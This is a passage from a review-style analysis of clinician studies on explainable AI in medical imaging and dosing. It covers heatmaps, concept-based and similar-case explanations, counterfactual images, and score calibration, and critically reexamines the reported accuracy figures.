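In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether a heatmap helps clinicians reject biased advice. They ran a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep blood gases at safe levels. Each description gave symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. The clinicians then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

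Two cases without AI gave a baseline. Three more came with ratings from a standard model, and another three with ratings from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with the ratings and the other 231 to see the ratings alone.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, so it coloured the collar bones, ribs and spine instead of the lungs.

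Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 points without a heatmap and by 4.4 points with one. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without a heatmap, to about 62%, and by 9.1 points with one. Clinicians given biased advice were 2.3 points more accurate with the heatmap than without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The researchers concluded that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. The interval does not rule out a heatmap benefit large enough to recover more than half of the loss, but even then clinicians would have been more accurate without AI.

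A doctor could see colour on a patient's collar bones and still accept a diagnosis of pneumonia, partly because a heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not what that evidence was. Nothing on the screen mentioned age, so to see the error a clinician had to know that the colours mark what the model used, realise that bones reveal age, and infer that the model was treating age as if it were pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

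A misplaced patch is also weak evidence of an error, because heatmaps for correct predictions are often misplaced too. A prediction based on a bad reason can still be correct, since many 80-year-olds with respiratory failure do have pneumonia. A clinician who dismisses the model's reasoning still has to make the diagnosis after seeing its high rating.

Some clinicians may not have examined the map closely. A systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment cannot show which of these reasons mattered most.

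### Radiologists who followed more good advice

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, came to a much more favourable conclusion. In early 2024 they asked 113 US radiologists whether each of 50 chest radiographs showed a lung lesion. Every radiologist saw an AI score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lesions found and the share of lesion-free images correctly cleared, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap added. Both groups took a little over ten seconds per image.

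With heatmaps, the radiologists followed 82.1% of the AI's correct predictions, up from 72.4%, but overruled 50.8% of its wrong ones, down from 57.7%. The researchers attribute the benefit of heatmaps mainly to experts following correct predictions more often and overruling wrong ones more often, but the radiologists did only the first.

The AI's published rates imply that it found 5 of the 7 lesions and cleared 40 of the other 43 images, so it was right on 45 of the 50. With the heatmap, the average radiologist got about 4.4 more of those 45 images right and about 0.3 fewer of the remaining five. There is no sign that heatmaps made radiologists better at catching the AI's errors, but five images are far too few to show that heatmaps made them worse, and the researchers report a significance test only for the correct predictions.

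At these rates, a heatmap would raise the total number of correct answers as long as the AI was wrong in fewer than about 58% of cases. A hospital might still not want the heatmap, because this total gives a missed cancer the same weight as a needless scan.

The entire gain came from fewer false alarms. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, compared with 71.4% for the AI. Judging by the balanced accuracies, radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of the lesion-free images with the score alone and 77% with the heatmap, while the AI cleared 93%. Radiologists looking for lesions tend to report doubtful shadows, and the heatmap may have reassured them when it highlighted a different area.

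The design of the score may have made the heatmap seem more helpful. The score ran from 0 (almost certainly a lesion) to 100 (almost certainly no lesion), and anything below 90 meant that the AI suspected a lesion. A radiologist could easily take an 85 as reassuring. A heatmap might make the score easier to interpret, but so might a plain label such as "lesion suspected", which the experiment did not test.

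Heatmaps did help people catch errors in the researchers' other experiment, in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected photographs of circuit boards. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. But the factory workers also had a photograph of a faultless board, and the heatmap marked where the inspected board seemed to differ from a faultless one. They could compare the marked component in both photographs to see whether anything was missing. A radiologist has at best an older image of the same patient for comparison. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points among untrained people recruited online, almost as much as the 7.7 points among factory workers, which suggests that the maps helped by directing people to a spot that almost anyone could check.

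### Separating the heatmap from the prediction

An experiment that compares an explained AI with no AI at all cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Jin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem when they asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, even though the heatmap had the advantage of coming last, when the surgeons had already considered each case twice.

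Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% became wrong. Most changes were therefore improvements, but the errors cancelled out much of the benefit.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed the heatmap before the prediction, reversing the usual order. In 2021, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. They judged each image first unaided, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the AI's prediction and its percentage confidence. The AI had performed well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment. It rated one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence.

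| Participants' accuracy | No AI | After the heatmap | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the AI was right, the heatmap made no difference to accuracy, and the verdict produced the whole improvement. When it was wrong, accuracy fell slightly at each step, though the researchers do not report this fall as statistically significant. Accuracy fell more among students (from 59.0% to 49.4%) than among qualified radiographers (from 68.6% to 64.3%). In examinations with a real abnormality, accuracy fell significantly after the heatmap and then recovered after the verdict.

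The students were also more easily persuaded. They said the heatmap had changed their minds in 23.5% of cases, compared with 14.3% for the radiographers, and that the AI's verdict had done so in 32.7%, compared with 19.3%. Trust fell by 0.7 points in both groups on a scale from 0 to 5. That was sensible given how often the AI was wrong, but the students still followed bad advice.

These results call for some caution because participants were close to chance on a yes-or-no question before they saw any AI output, and most used a phone or home computer, on which a fine fracture is hard to see. They also gave their heatmap answers for each image but their verdict answers for the whole examination, so the table's columns are not strictly comparable.

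### Sound advice with a faulty explanation

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is good. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It explains each dose by listing how much inputs such as past blood glucose and earlier doses contributed to it, using a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of inputs.

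Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases without AI, then with the AI's dose, and then with both the dose and the explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Their doses differed from an expert panel's recommendations by an average of 1.14 units in the first round, 1.01 in the second and 0.89 in the third. The last improvement was not statistically significant. Confidence rose with each round, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 on a ten-point scale, including among the senior clinicians, whose accuracy hardly changed.

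For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the inputs and contributions, without telling the clinicians, so that the explanations contradicted medical knowledge. They left the AI's dose unchanged. The benefit of the explanation shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for the four junior clinicians.

At least some clinicians must therefore have read the explanations and reacted to them. But the researchers measured the benefit with a score that combines dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who kept a good dose but felt less sure of it would score lower, even though doubt is a reasonable response to a nonsensical explanation. The result suggests that a bad explanation can reduce the benefit of good advice, but eight clinicians and ten cases are too few to estimate reliably how often this would happen.

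The same system illustrates a less obvious danger, which comes from constraining explanations to agree with medical knowledge. Doctors helped the researchers do this. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down the day before and his blood glucose after lunch had gone up. The original explanation treated this combination as a reason to lower the next dose. The researchers judged that to be an error in the explanation, and the constrained version treats the combination as a reason to raise the dose. However, the original may have accurately described a mistake in the dosing model, in which case the correction would hide that mistake from the clinicians who most need to see it.

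### What could explain the different results

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed by when researchers added a heatmap. For Jabbour and colleagues, the last two columns compare the standard model with the biased models, because even the standard model was not always right. For Rainey and colleagues, the same columns show the effect of the heatmap before participants saw the verdict.

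| Study | Who judged what | Share of wrong or biased advice | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians, causes of respiratory failure | 50% | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Senoner and colleagues | Radiologists, lung lesions | 10% | +9.7 | −6.9 |
| Senoner and colleagues | Factory workers, circuit boards | 2.5% | +5.1 | +10.5 |
| Rainey and colleagues | Radiographers and students, arm and hand X-rays | 43% | 0.0 | −3.5 |

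Only the factory workers became clearly better at rejecting wrong advice. The medical studies differ mainly in how much a heatmap helps when the advice is right, and that effect matters most to the overall result when wrong advice is rare. Senoner and colleagues' radiologists saw correct advice nine times out of ten, so following the AI more often was bound to raise their scores.

Senoner and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller in the respiratory failure experiment because its clinicians saw biased heatmaps as well as ordinary ones, which may have reduced their trust in the AI. The falling trust among the radiographers fits this explanation. If it is correct, the benefit of heatmaps depends partly on users seeing few bad ones, and would shrink at a hospital where the model works poorly.

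The tasks also differ. A lung lesion is a single spot that a heatmap can mark, and radiologists look for such spots every day. The clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment worked on general wards and combined the radiograph with the patient's history and blood tests, so a heatmap of the radiograph covered only part of their evidence.

Other experiments also give little reason to think that heatmaps help clinicians notice wrong advice. In the largest experiment of its kind that Ud Din and colleagues found, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither a heatmap alone nor one with numerical details reduced their overreliance on wrong suggestions, even though the researchers had designed those explanations by hand. In the breast cancer experiment whose four decision aids left trust unchanged, clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

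Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. A pooled estimate would help to settle the size of the effect, but the reviewers decided against calculating one because the studies differed too much in their tasks, explanations and outcome measures. Nearly two-thirds of the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias.

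In a count of favourable results, explanations had a positive effect on trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and on diagnostic decisions in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, both with formats designed to make clinicians compare alternatives, and two found harm.

The figure for diagnostic decisions is probably too optimistic. The reviewers list the neurosurgeon study among the positive results because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that rise came from the AI's prediction. Any other study that compared explained AI with no AI would inflate the count in the same way.

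### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

Heatmaps and SHAP charts are post-hoc explanations, which software computes for a model that is already trained. In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued that such explanations give clinicians false reassurance about individual patients. According to the summary of this argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general, but a clinician with one patient often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense and has to fall back on intuition.

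Rudin (2019) raised a more basic objection to post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched everything the model computes could replace the model, and any other explanation must sometimes misdescribe it. Critics also point out that knowing how a model reached an answer is different from having a reason to believe it, since the age-predicting model's diagnosis would still have been wrong even if its heatmap had been perfectly faithful.

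Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that these explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. Doctors rely on a senior colleague's explanation of a diagnosis even though it rarely reproduces the mental process behind it. Scientists likewise learn from idealised models that are literally false. In their view, clinicians need a practical understanding of how the output would change if the patient's data changed. In an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021), explanations improved people's ability to predict such changes in output.

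The philosophers also claim that explanations help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Their main medical evidence is Senoner and colleagues' statement that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. The radiologists were not, so the evidence supports a narrower defence, that a heatmap can make clinicians more accurate without helping them notice when the AI is wrong. This benefit does little to answer the charge of false reassurance.

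In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a group of more than 40 researchers that includes Ghassemi, propose giving up on post-hoc explanation as a way to build users' trust. They write about AI in general and do not object to developers using the same tools to find faults in a model. For users, they want qualified experts to verify a system by testing its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making any claim about its inner workings.

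Such testing could have exposed the age-predicting model before it reached a clinician, because its predictions would have been wrong for many patients over 80. Testing is less useful for judging a single case, because a radiologist who knows that an AI is right on 90% of radiographs still has to work out whether the current one is among the other 10%.

Cinà and colleagues argue that a hospital can require both thorough testing and explanations. They also argue that the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a viewer who recognises a kidney under the coloured patch cannot know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Clinicians can judge the meaning of an entry in a patient's record, such as body mass index or blood glucose. If a chart gives most of the weight to a glucose reading that the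 clinician knows is a laboratory error, the clinician has a specific reason to doubt the prediction. The insulin system explained its doses with inputs of this kind, and the junior clinicians did respond to explanations that made no sense, even though nobody had altered the doses.

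## Explanations by clinical concept, similar case and altered image

A dermatologist can check an explanation such as "black dots at the edge of the mole" by looking for the dots. A patch of colour on the image is harder to check because it doesn't name a feature. Some designers have therefore built software that names the features it detects. Others have built software that retrieves similar images from earlier patients, or redraws the current image until the prediction changes.

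### From a skin image to a list of named features

A concept-based system predicts features that clinicians already use and derives the diagnosis from them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes one built to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles (nevi) on magnified photographs of the skin.

1. The researchers listed ten features that suggest melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and eight that suggest a nevus, such as a symmetrical arrangement of colours.
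2. Fourteen dermatologists went through 3,611 images of lesions that had a biopsy result. Knowing the result, they picked the features that explained it and outlined where each one was.
3. A neural network learned from these labels to score each feature.
4. For a new image, the software counts the melanoma features that the network detects. With two or more, the diagnosis is melanoma, and with fewer it is a nevus.
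5. The screen shows the diagnosis, the names of the detected features, a note that the evidence is strong or only partial, and a white outline around the relevant area.

The outline comes from the strongest fifth of the values in a Grad-CAM map for the feature. Two dermatologists whom the researchers had consulted complained that the colours in ordinary heatmaps hid the lesion and made them switch between two images.

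To make the outlines match those of dermatologists, the researchers trained the network to minimise

*L* = *L*_C + 10 *L*_A.

*L*_C measures errors in the feature scores. *L*_A is one minus the average overlap between the network's maps and the dermatologists' outlines. Overlap is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so two regions of 100 pixels each that share 50 have an overlap of 0.5.

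The system's balanced accuracy on new images was 81%, compared with 80% for a network trained directly on the diagnoses, so naming the features did not reduce accuracy here. Its attributions were on average 35.9 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, while the ratio for the ordinary network was 4.1. The higher ratio is reassuring because rulers and surgical ink usually lie outside the lesion, but it partly results from training that rewarded attributions inside the outlines.

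Named features can still mislead. The network learns whatever image pattern occurs with a label, so its score for "white lines" might depend on something that often appears alongside them. The screen would still show the label "white lines", and a dermatologist who found some inside the outline would probably conclude that the explanation was correct.

Dermatologists also disagree about which features are present. Chanda and colleagues found that the features chosen by pairs of clinicians for the same image had an average overlap of only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between clinicians and the system was 0.27. The researchers present this as good alignment, and it is when judged against how well clinicians agree with each other. But a clinician who can't see a feature the system reports has only weak evidence of an error, because a colleague might well have reported it too.

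The most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless lesion that looks like a melanoma. One dermatologist had labelled every image in the set and chosen this feature for most of the nevi. It is hardly a feature, since identifying it requires already knowing that the lesion isn't a melanoma. Many participants in the later experiment disagreed with this explanation.

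The worst case is a melanoma that lacks the listed features, or has features that the network fails to detect. The software then classifies it as a nevus and explains why it looks harmless. Chanda and colleagues accept that restricting a network to dermatologists' vocabulary may stop it from using patterns that humans have not noticed.

### What the explanations did for dermatologists

In the second half of 2022, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, tested the system in three rounds at least two weeks apart. Each diagnosed 14 lesions, the same ones in every round. They worked alone in the first round, saw the system's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third.

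Clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the system's diagnosis, and to 73.2% when they also saw its explanation, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Compared with the diagnosis alone, adding the explanation raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system's decisions by 18%.

They also agreed with the system slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases compared with 77.1%. When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. The confidence interval for that change runs from a 1.2-point decrease to a 10.9-point increase, so the explanations may have had no effect on overreliance or may have made it noticeably worse, and they are unlikely to have greatly improved error detection. Trust did not depend on whether the system had strong evidence for any feature, averaging 6.95 out of 10 when it did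 and 6.96 when it did not.

A second experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), produced a better result. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then, about three weeks later, with its explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase of roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

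The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference from 2024. The newer classifier was more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. The screen showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, while the earlier one could show several. The dermatologists also only had to diagnose, whereas in 2022 they had to rate their confidence and trust too.

Some of the gain could come from practice or memory, as in the study of ear disease, because every dermatologist saw the lesions with the plain AI first and the explained AI second, and no group saw them with the plain AI twice. Chanda and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists had poor memory for images they had seen before, which makes memory less likely but doesn't rule out practice. The 2022 experiment used the same fixed order, so practice or memory could also explain some of its small gain.

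The two systems also produce their diagnoses differently. The first derives the diagnosis from the features by a rule, so the explanation is the reason for the diagnosis. The 2025 network predicts the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs, which let the researchers train it on images without feature labels. This improved the classifier, but a lesion can receive a diagnosis that its listed features do not support.

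The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. The dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the AI's diagnosis than when they agreed, averaging 19.6 versus 14.2 with the plain AI and 22.7 versus 16.7 with the explanation. For cases in which the AI was wrong, the explanation made no significant difference to their eye movements. The researchers give no separate accuracy for those cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone notice an error. Noticing errors would matter more on images from an outside clinic, where the classifier's balanced accuracy fell to 76.9%.

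### Finding similar cases

An example-based system uses the network to compute an embedding of every image in an archive, and stores each embedding with the patient's diagnosis. When a new image arrives, the system computes its embedding, measures the distance to all the stored ones, and shows the few closest images with their diagnoses.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the new image is at (2, 1), archive image A at (2, 2) and archive image B at (5, 5). The distance to A is 1, and the distance to B is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so A comes first on the screen.

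Whether two cases count as similar depends on what the network has learned to represent. It may place two tissue slides close together because the same laboratory stained them. The search also returns the nearest cases even when they are poor matches. If the archive contains no example of a rare disease, the search returns cases of the nearest common disease, and a clinician who can't see how distant they are has no warning.

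The most serious problem is that the neighbours are not independent evidence, because the prediction usually comes from the same embedding. A network that places a harmless mole among the melanomas will both predict melanoma and retrieve melanomas, so the clinician sees a wrong diagnosis alongside cases that appear to support it. Software can count how often the model was right about the neighbours, which is more informative than the pictures alone, but they may still be the wrong cases for comparison.

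One response is to let the expert change what "similar" means. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019), Cai and colleagues at Google let pathologists do this in SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), a search tool that finds tissue resembling a selected area of a slide. A pathologist may want tissue with the same arrangement of glands in one search and the same type of cell in the next, and no fixed distance measure can serve both purposes.

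The team added three controls. Pathologists could crop the search to a smaller region, choose good results and ask for more like them, or move a slider for a named concept such as fused glands. The slider works by shifting the embedding before the search. If *q* is the embedding of the selected tissue and *v* is the direction that separates images with fused glands from images without them, the software searches from

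*q*′ = *q* + *s* × *v*,

where *s* is the position of the slider.

The pathologists preferred this version to an ordinary search screen. They found the results more useful for diagnosis and trusted the algorithm more, with no loss of accuracy. They also used the controls to test the algorithm, which the designers had not planned. A pathologist who turns up the "fused glands" control and sees no more fused glands learns that the search does not represent them well, a check that a static row of similar cases doesn't allow.

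### Similar cases compared with heatmaps

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared explanations by similar case with heatmaps. In 2022, the researchers gave 220 physicians chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI, some of it deliberately wrong. One group saw local, feature-based explanations, which marked the important part of the radiograph. The other saw global, prototype-based explanations, which showed radiographs from earlier cases with the same diagnosis.

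| Physicians' accuracy | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marked area | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Earlier cases | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians were clearly more accurate with the marked area than with the other explanation when the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of their answers were wrong with either explanation. At these rates, marking the area makes physicians more accurate overall unless the AI is wrong in more than three-quarters of cases.

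The physicians who saw a marked area also accepted or rejected the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust". But the type of explanation made no significant difference to how useful the physicians found the AI or how confident they felt.

In a skin cancer study by Tschandl and colleagues (2020), clinicians became more accurate when they saw the AI's probability for each possible diagnosis, but not when they saw similar images with known diagnoses, according to *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

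The results of Gomez and colleagues' own experiment favoured similar cases, though its design cannot show why. They recruited 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each read eight cases, all with a photograph of the patient's throat, and judged whether the patient had a streptococcal infection. The first four cases came with the Modified Centor Score, a standard rule based on age, fever, cough, swollen glands and the state of the tonsils. The other four came with an AI's prediction and one of three additions, which the researchers assigned at random: the AI's performance figures, a bar chart of how much signs such as pus or redness contributed to the prediction, or photographs of earlier cases.

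| Support | Infections found | Healthy throats cleared | Agreement with the advice | Trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor Score | 10% | 75% | 42% | 4.95 |
| AI with performance figures | 62% | 77% | 69% | 4.65 |
| AI with feature contributions | 60% | 65% | 63% | 4.62 |
| AI with earlier cases | 62% | 90% | 76% | 4.82 |

The researchers wrote all the verdicts themselves instead of using a working AI, and every verdict was correct. Because of this, and because each set had two infected and two healthy patients, the agreement column is the average of the two columns before it. A participant who accepted each verdict without looking at the throat would have scored 100%. The higher score with earlier cases could mean that the photographs helped people to judge the throat, or that they made more people accept the verdict. Telling these explanations apart would require some wrong verdicts.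 Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which they accepted to keep the survey short. Many other studies of explanations share it.

The earlier cases were also better than real software is likely to supply. The researchers hand-picked two that looked like the current patient's and had the same result, plus two with the opposite result. Real software might retrieve a photograph because it has the same lighting.

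The comparison with the Centor Score is less fair than it looks, because the score showed a likelihood of 11–17% for infected patients. Anyone forced to choose yes or no at those odds would sensibly choose no, which probably explains why participants found so few infections. They trusted the score more than the AI but agreed with the score far less often. They were more likely to send healthy patients for a confirmatory test when using the AI with performance figures (45%) or feature contributions (51%) than when using the score (30%).

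### Altering the image until the prediction changes

A counterfactual system answers a different question: how would this image have to change for the model to predict something else? For a mole that a classifier calls melanoma, software looks for an image that is as close as possible to the original but that the classifier calls benign. In symbols, it searches for the *x*′ that minimises

*d*(*x*, *x*′) + *λ* × *ℓ*(*f*(*x*′), benign),

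where *x* is the original image, *d* measures how much the image has changed, *f* is the classifier, *ℓ* is a penalty that falls as the prediction moves towards benign, and *λ* sets how much that penalty matters.

Searching for an altered image that changes a classifier's prediction usually explains nothing if the software can change any pixel, because a faint pattern of noise, invisible to a person, is often enough to do this. Developers therefore use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic images. The software converts a photo of a mole into the list of numbers the generative model uses to represent it, adjusts the numbers until the classifier changes its answer, and turns them back into an image. The screen shows the original and altered images side by side, and the viewer looks for the difference.

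If the altered mole has lost its dark, irregular border, the border probably mattered to the classifier. If the mole looks the same but the skin around it has become paler, the classifier may be using skin colour. A heatmap could not show this clearly, because a colour change affects the whole image.

The generative model is a second source of error. It may have learned from its training images to associate benign moles with paler skin, in which case it will lighten the skin whenever it makes a mole look benign, even if the classifier ignores skin colour. A prediction can also usually be flipped in more than one way, so a single altered image may leave out other features that mattered. Finally, the altered image only shows a change that affects the classifier's output. If a radiograph is classified as "normal" once a shadow is removed, the edited image does not show what the patient's lungs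 would look like after treatment, though a hurried reader may well assume it does.

These risks are easier to manage when specialists study many altered images before anyone uses the classifier on patients. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (DeGrave and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking lesions. The researchers generated pairs of images, one that the classifier scored as more malignant and one that it scored as more benign, and dermatologists described how the two differed.

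The dermatologists found that the classifiers used some of the features they use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. But the classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance can depend on the camera and lighting, so a clinic with different equipment might get different predictions for the same mole. This is a useful warning for a developer or a hospital choosing a product, but a dermatologist couldn't use it to tell whether the classifier was wrong about a particular patient.

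The best-known test with people judging individual images is by Mertes and colleagues (2022), who randomly assigned 118 people to see altered images or one of two kinds of heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues report that the altered images did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and a radiologist might find flaws in an altered radiograph that convinces other people.

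### How the explanation types compare across 51 studies

Ud Din and colleagues' review of clinicians' evaluations compares the types of explanation. Of the 51 studies, 37 tested attributions, 11 tested examples (a group that includes counterfactuals) and six tested clinical concepts, with some testing more than one. The reviewers conclude that examples and concepts were associated with better results on objective measures, such as diagnostic accuracy, more consistently than heatmaps were. They suggest that clinicians have to think when they make a comparison but can look at a heatmap passively.

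In one study, 16 clinicians saw similar cases and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a study of prostate cancer on MRI, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly and complained that the heatmaps marked the wrong places. In another study of the same task, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately with interactive, concept-based explanations. These studies used different models and images, so the type of explanation is only one possible reason for the difference in results.

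The reviewers found 9,305 records and narrowed them to the 51 studies, with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assisting in the screening and extraction and people checking the results. They graded each study on five questions about its method and then lowered the grade for small samples. Any study with fewer than ten clinicians counted as having a high risk of bias, and a low risk required at least 20, which helps to explain why only eight studies reached that grade. (The three grades add up to 52 studies, so at least one count is off.)

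Those eight studies give little support for the conclusion about objective results. Most of them tested heatmaps, including the study in which neurosurgeons gained almost nothing beyond the AI's prediction. The reviewers' case for the alternatives relies on two studies. One is Mertes and colleagues' experiment, which had 118 lay participants, though the reviewers include them in their total of 861 clinicians. In the other, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations that named anatomical landmarks and aspects of image quality in pregnancy ultrasound scans. They rated the explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases, but these ratings do not measure how well the clinicians diagnosed.

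In a study by Gallée and colleagues (2024), six clinicians became more confident when given explanations, whether the AI was right or wrong. The explanations were typical examples and scores for named attributes, so the reviewers misplace this result when they list it among the failings of attribution methods such as heatmaps. If anything, it suggests that concepts and examples can produce the same false reassurance as heatmaps.

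Neither of the melanoma experiments by Chanda and colleagues is among the 51, although both tested concept-based explanations and had more participants than the ultrasound study. Prinster and colleagues' experiment is also missing, although it is the only one of these to compare similar cases with marked areas both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. The reviewers may have left it out because they excluded explanations that researchers had made by hand.

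## Showing how reliable a prediction is

Heatmaps, named features and similar cases leave the clinician to work out whether a prediction is wrong. An interface can instead show how likely the prediction is to be right. This may help, since the decision margin identified wrong flags better than heatmaps did in Chapagai and colleagues' study. A radiologist in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained about the lack of this information: "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

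### What the number has to mean

Most classifiers produce a number between 0 and 1, but that number is not necessarily a probability. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people who labelled joint radiographs saw a prediction, a Grad-CAM heatmap and a figure described on screen as the AI's confidence. The figure was not the probability that the prediction was correct, and they could not have known this from the description.

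A calibrated score matches how often the finding is present:

P(finding present | score = *p*) = *p*, for every *p*.

Developers check how reliable a model's scores are by grouping cases with similar scores and counting how many in each group have the finding. The table shows invented results for a pneumonia model on 300 radiographs, half taken in the X-ray department and half taken at the bedside with a portable machine.

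| Score | Pneumonia, all patients | Department X-ray | Bedside X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 of 100 | 16 of 50 (32%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| 0.60 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| 0.90 | 90 of 100 | 49 of 50 (98%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated over all patients, but its scores are too low for every X-ray taken in the radiology department and too high for every one taken at the bedside, by an average of 13 percentage points. Bedside images are often hazy, and the model may have mistaken some of the haze for pneumonia. A doctor in intensive care, where nearly all X-rays are taken at the bedside, would see "60%" when the true figure was 40%. The developer's overall check would not detect this error, so showing reliability accurately requires a check on patients like the one on the screen.

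Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a score is useful. In a clinic where a tenth of patients have pneumonia, a model that gave everyone a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor couldn't use the scores to distinguish patients who are likely to have pneumonia from those who aren't.

The raw scores of neural networks are often too extreme. A common correction, which Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017, divides the log-odds by a constant chosen using data from patients the model did not see in training. With a constant of 2, a score of 95% becomes 81%. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the model gets no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The constant is also the same for every patient, so this method can't correct the scores of the two groups in the table.

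A calibrated model can become miscalibrated at another hospital even if the disease looks identical there. Suppose half of the patients at the first hospital have pneumonia, and the model correctly gives one patient's image an 80% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 4 to 1. Since the odds were even before the image was taken, the image multiplied them by four. At a hospital where only 10% of patients have pneumonia, the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the same image gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31%, but the screen still shows 80%.

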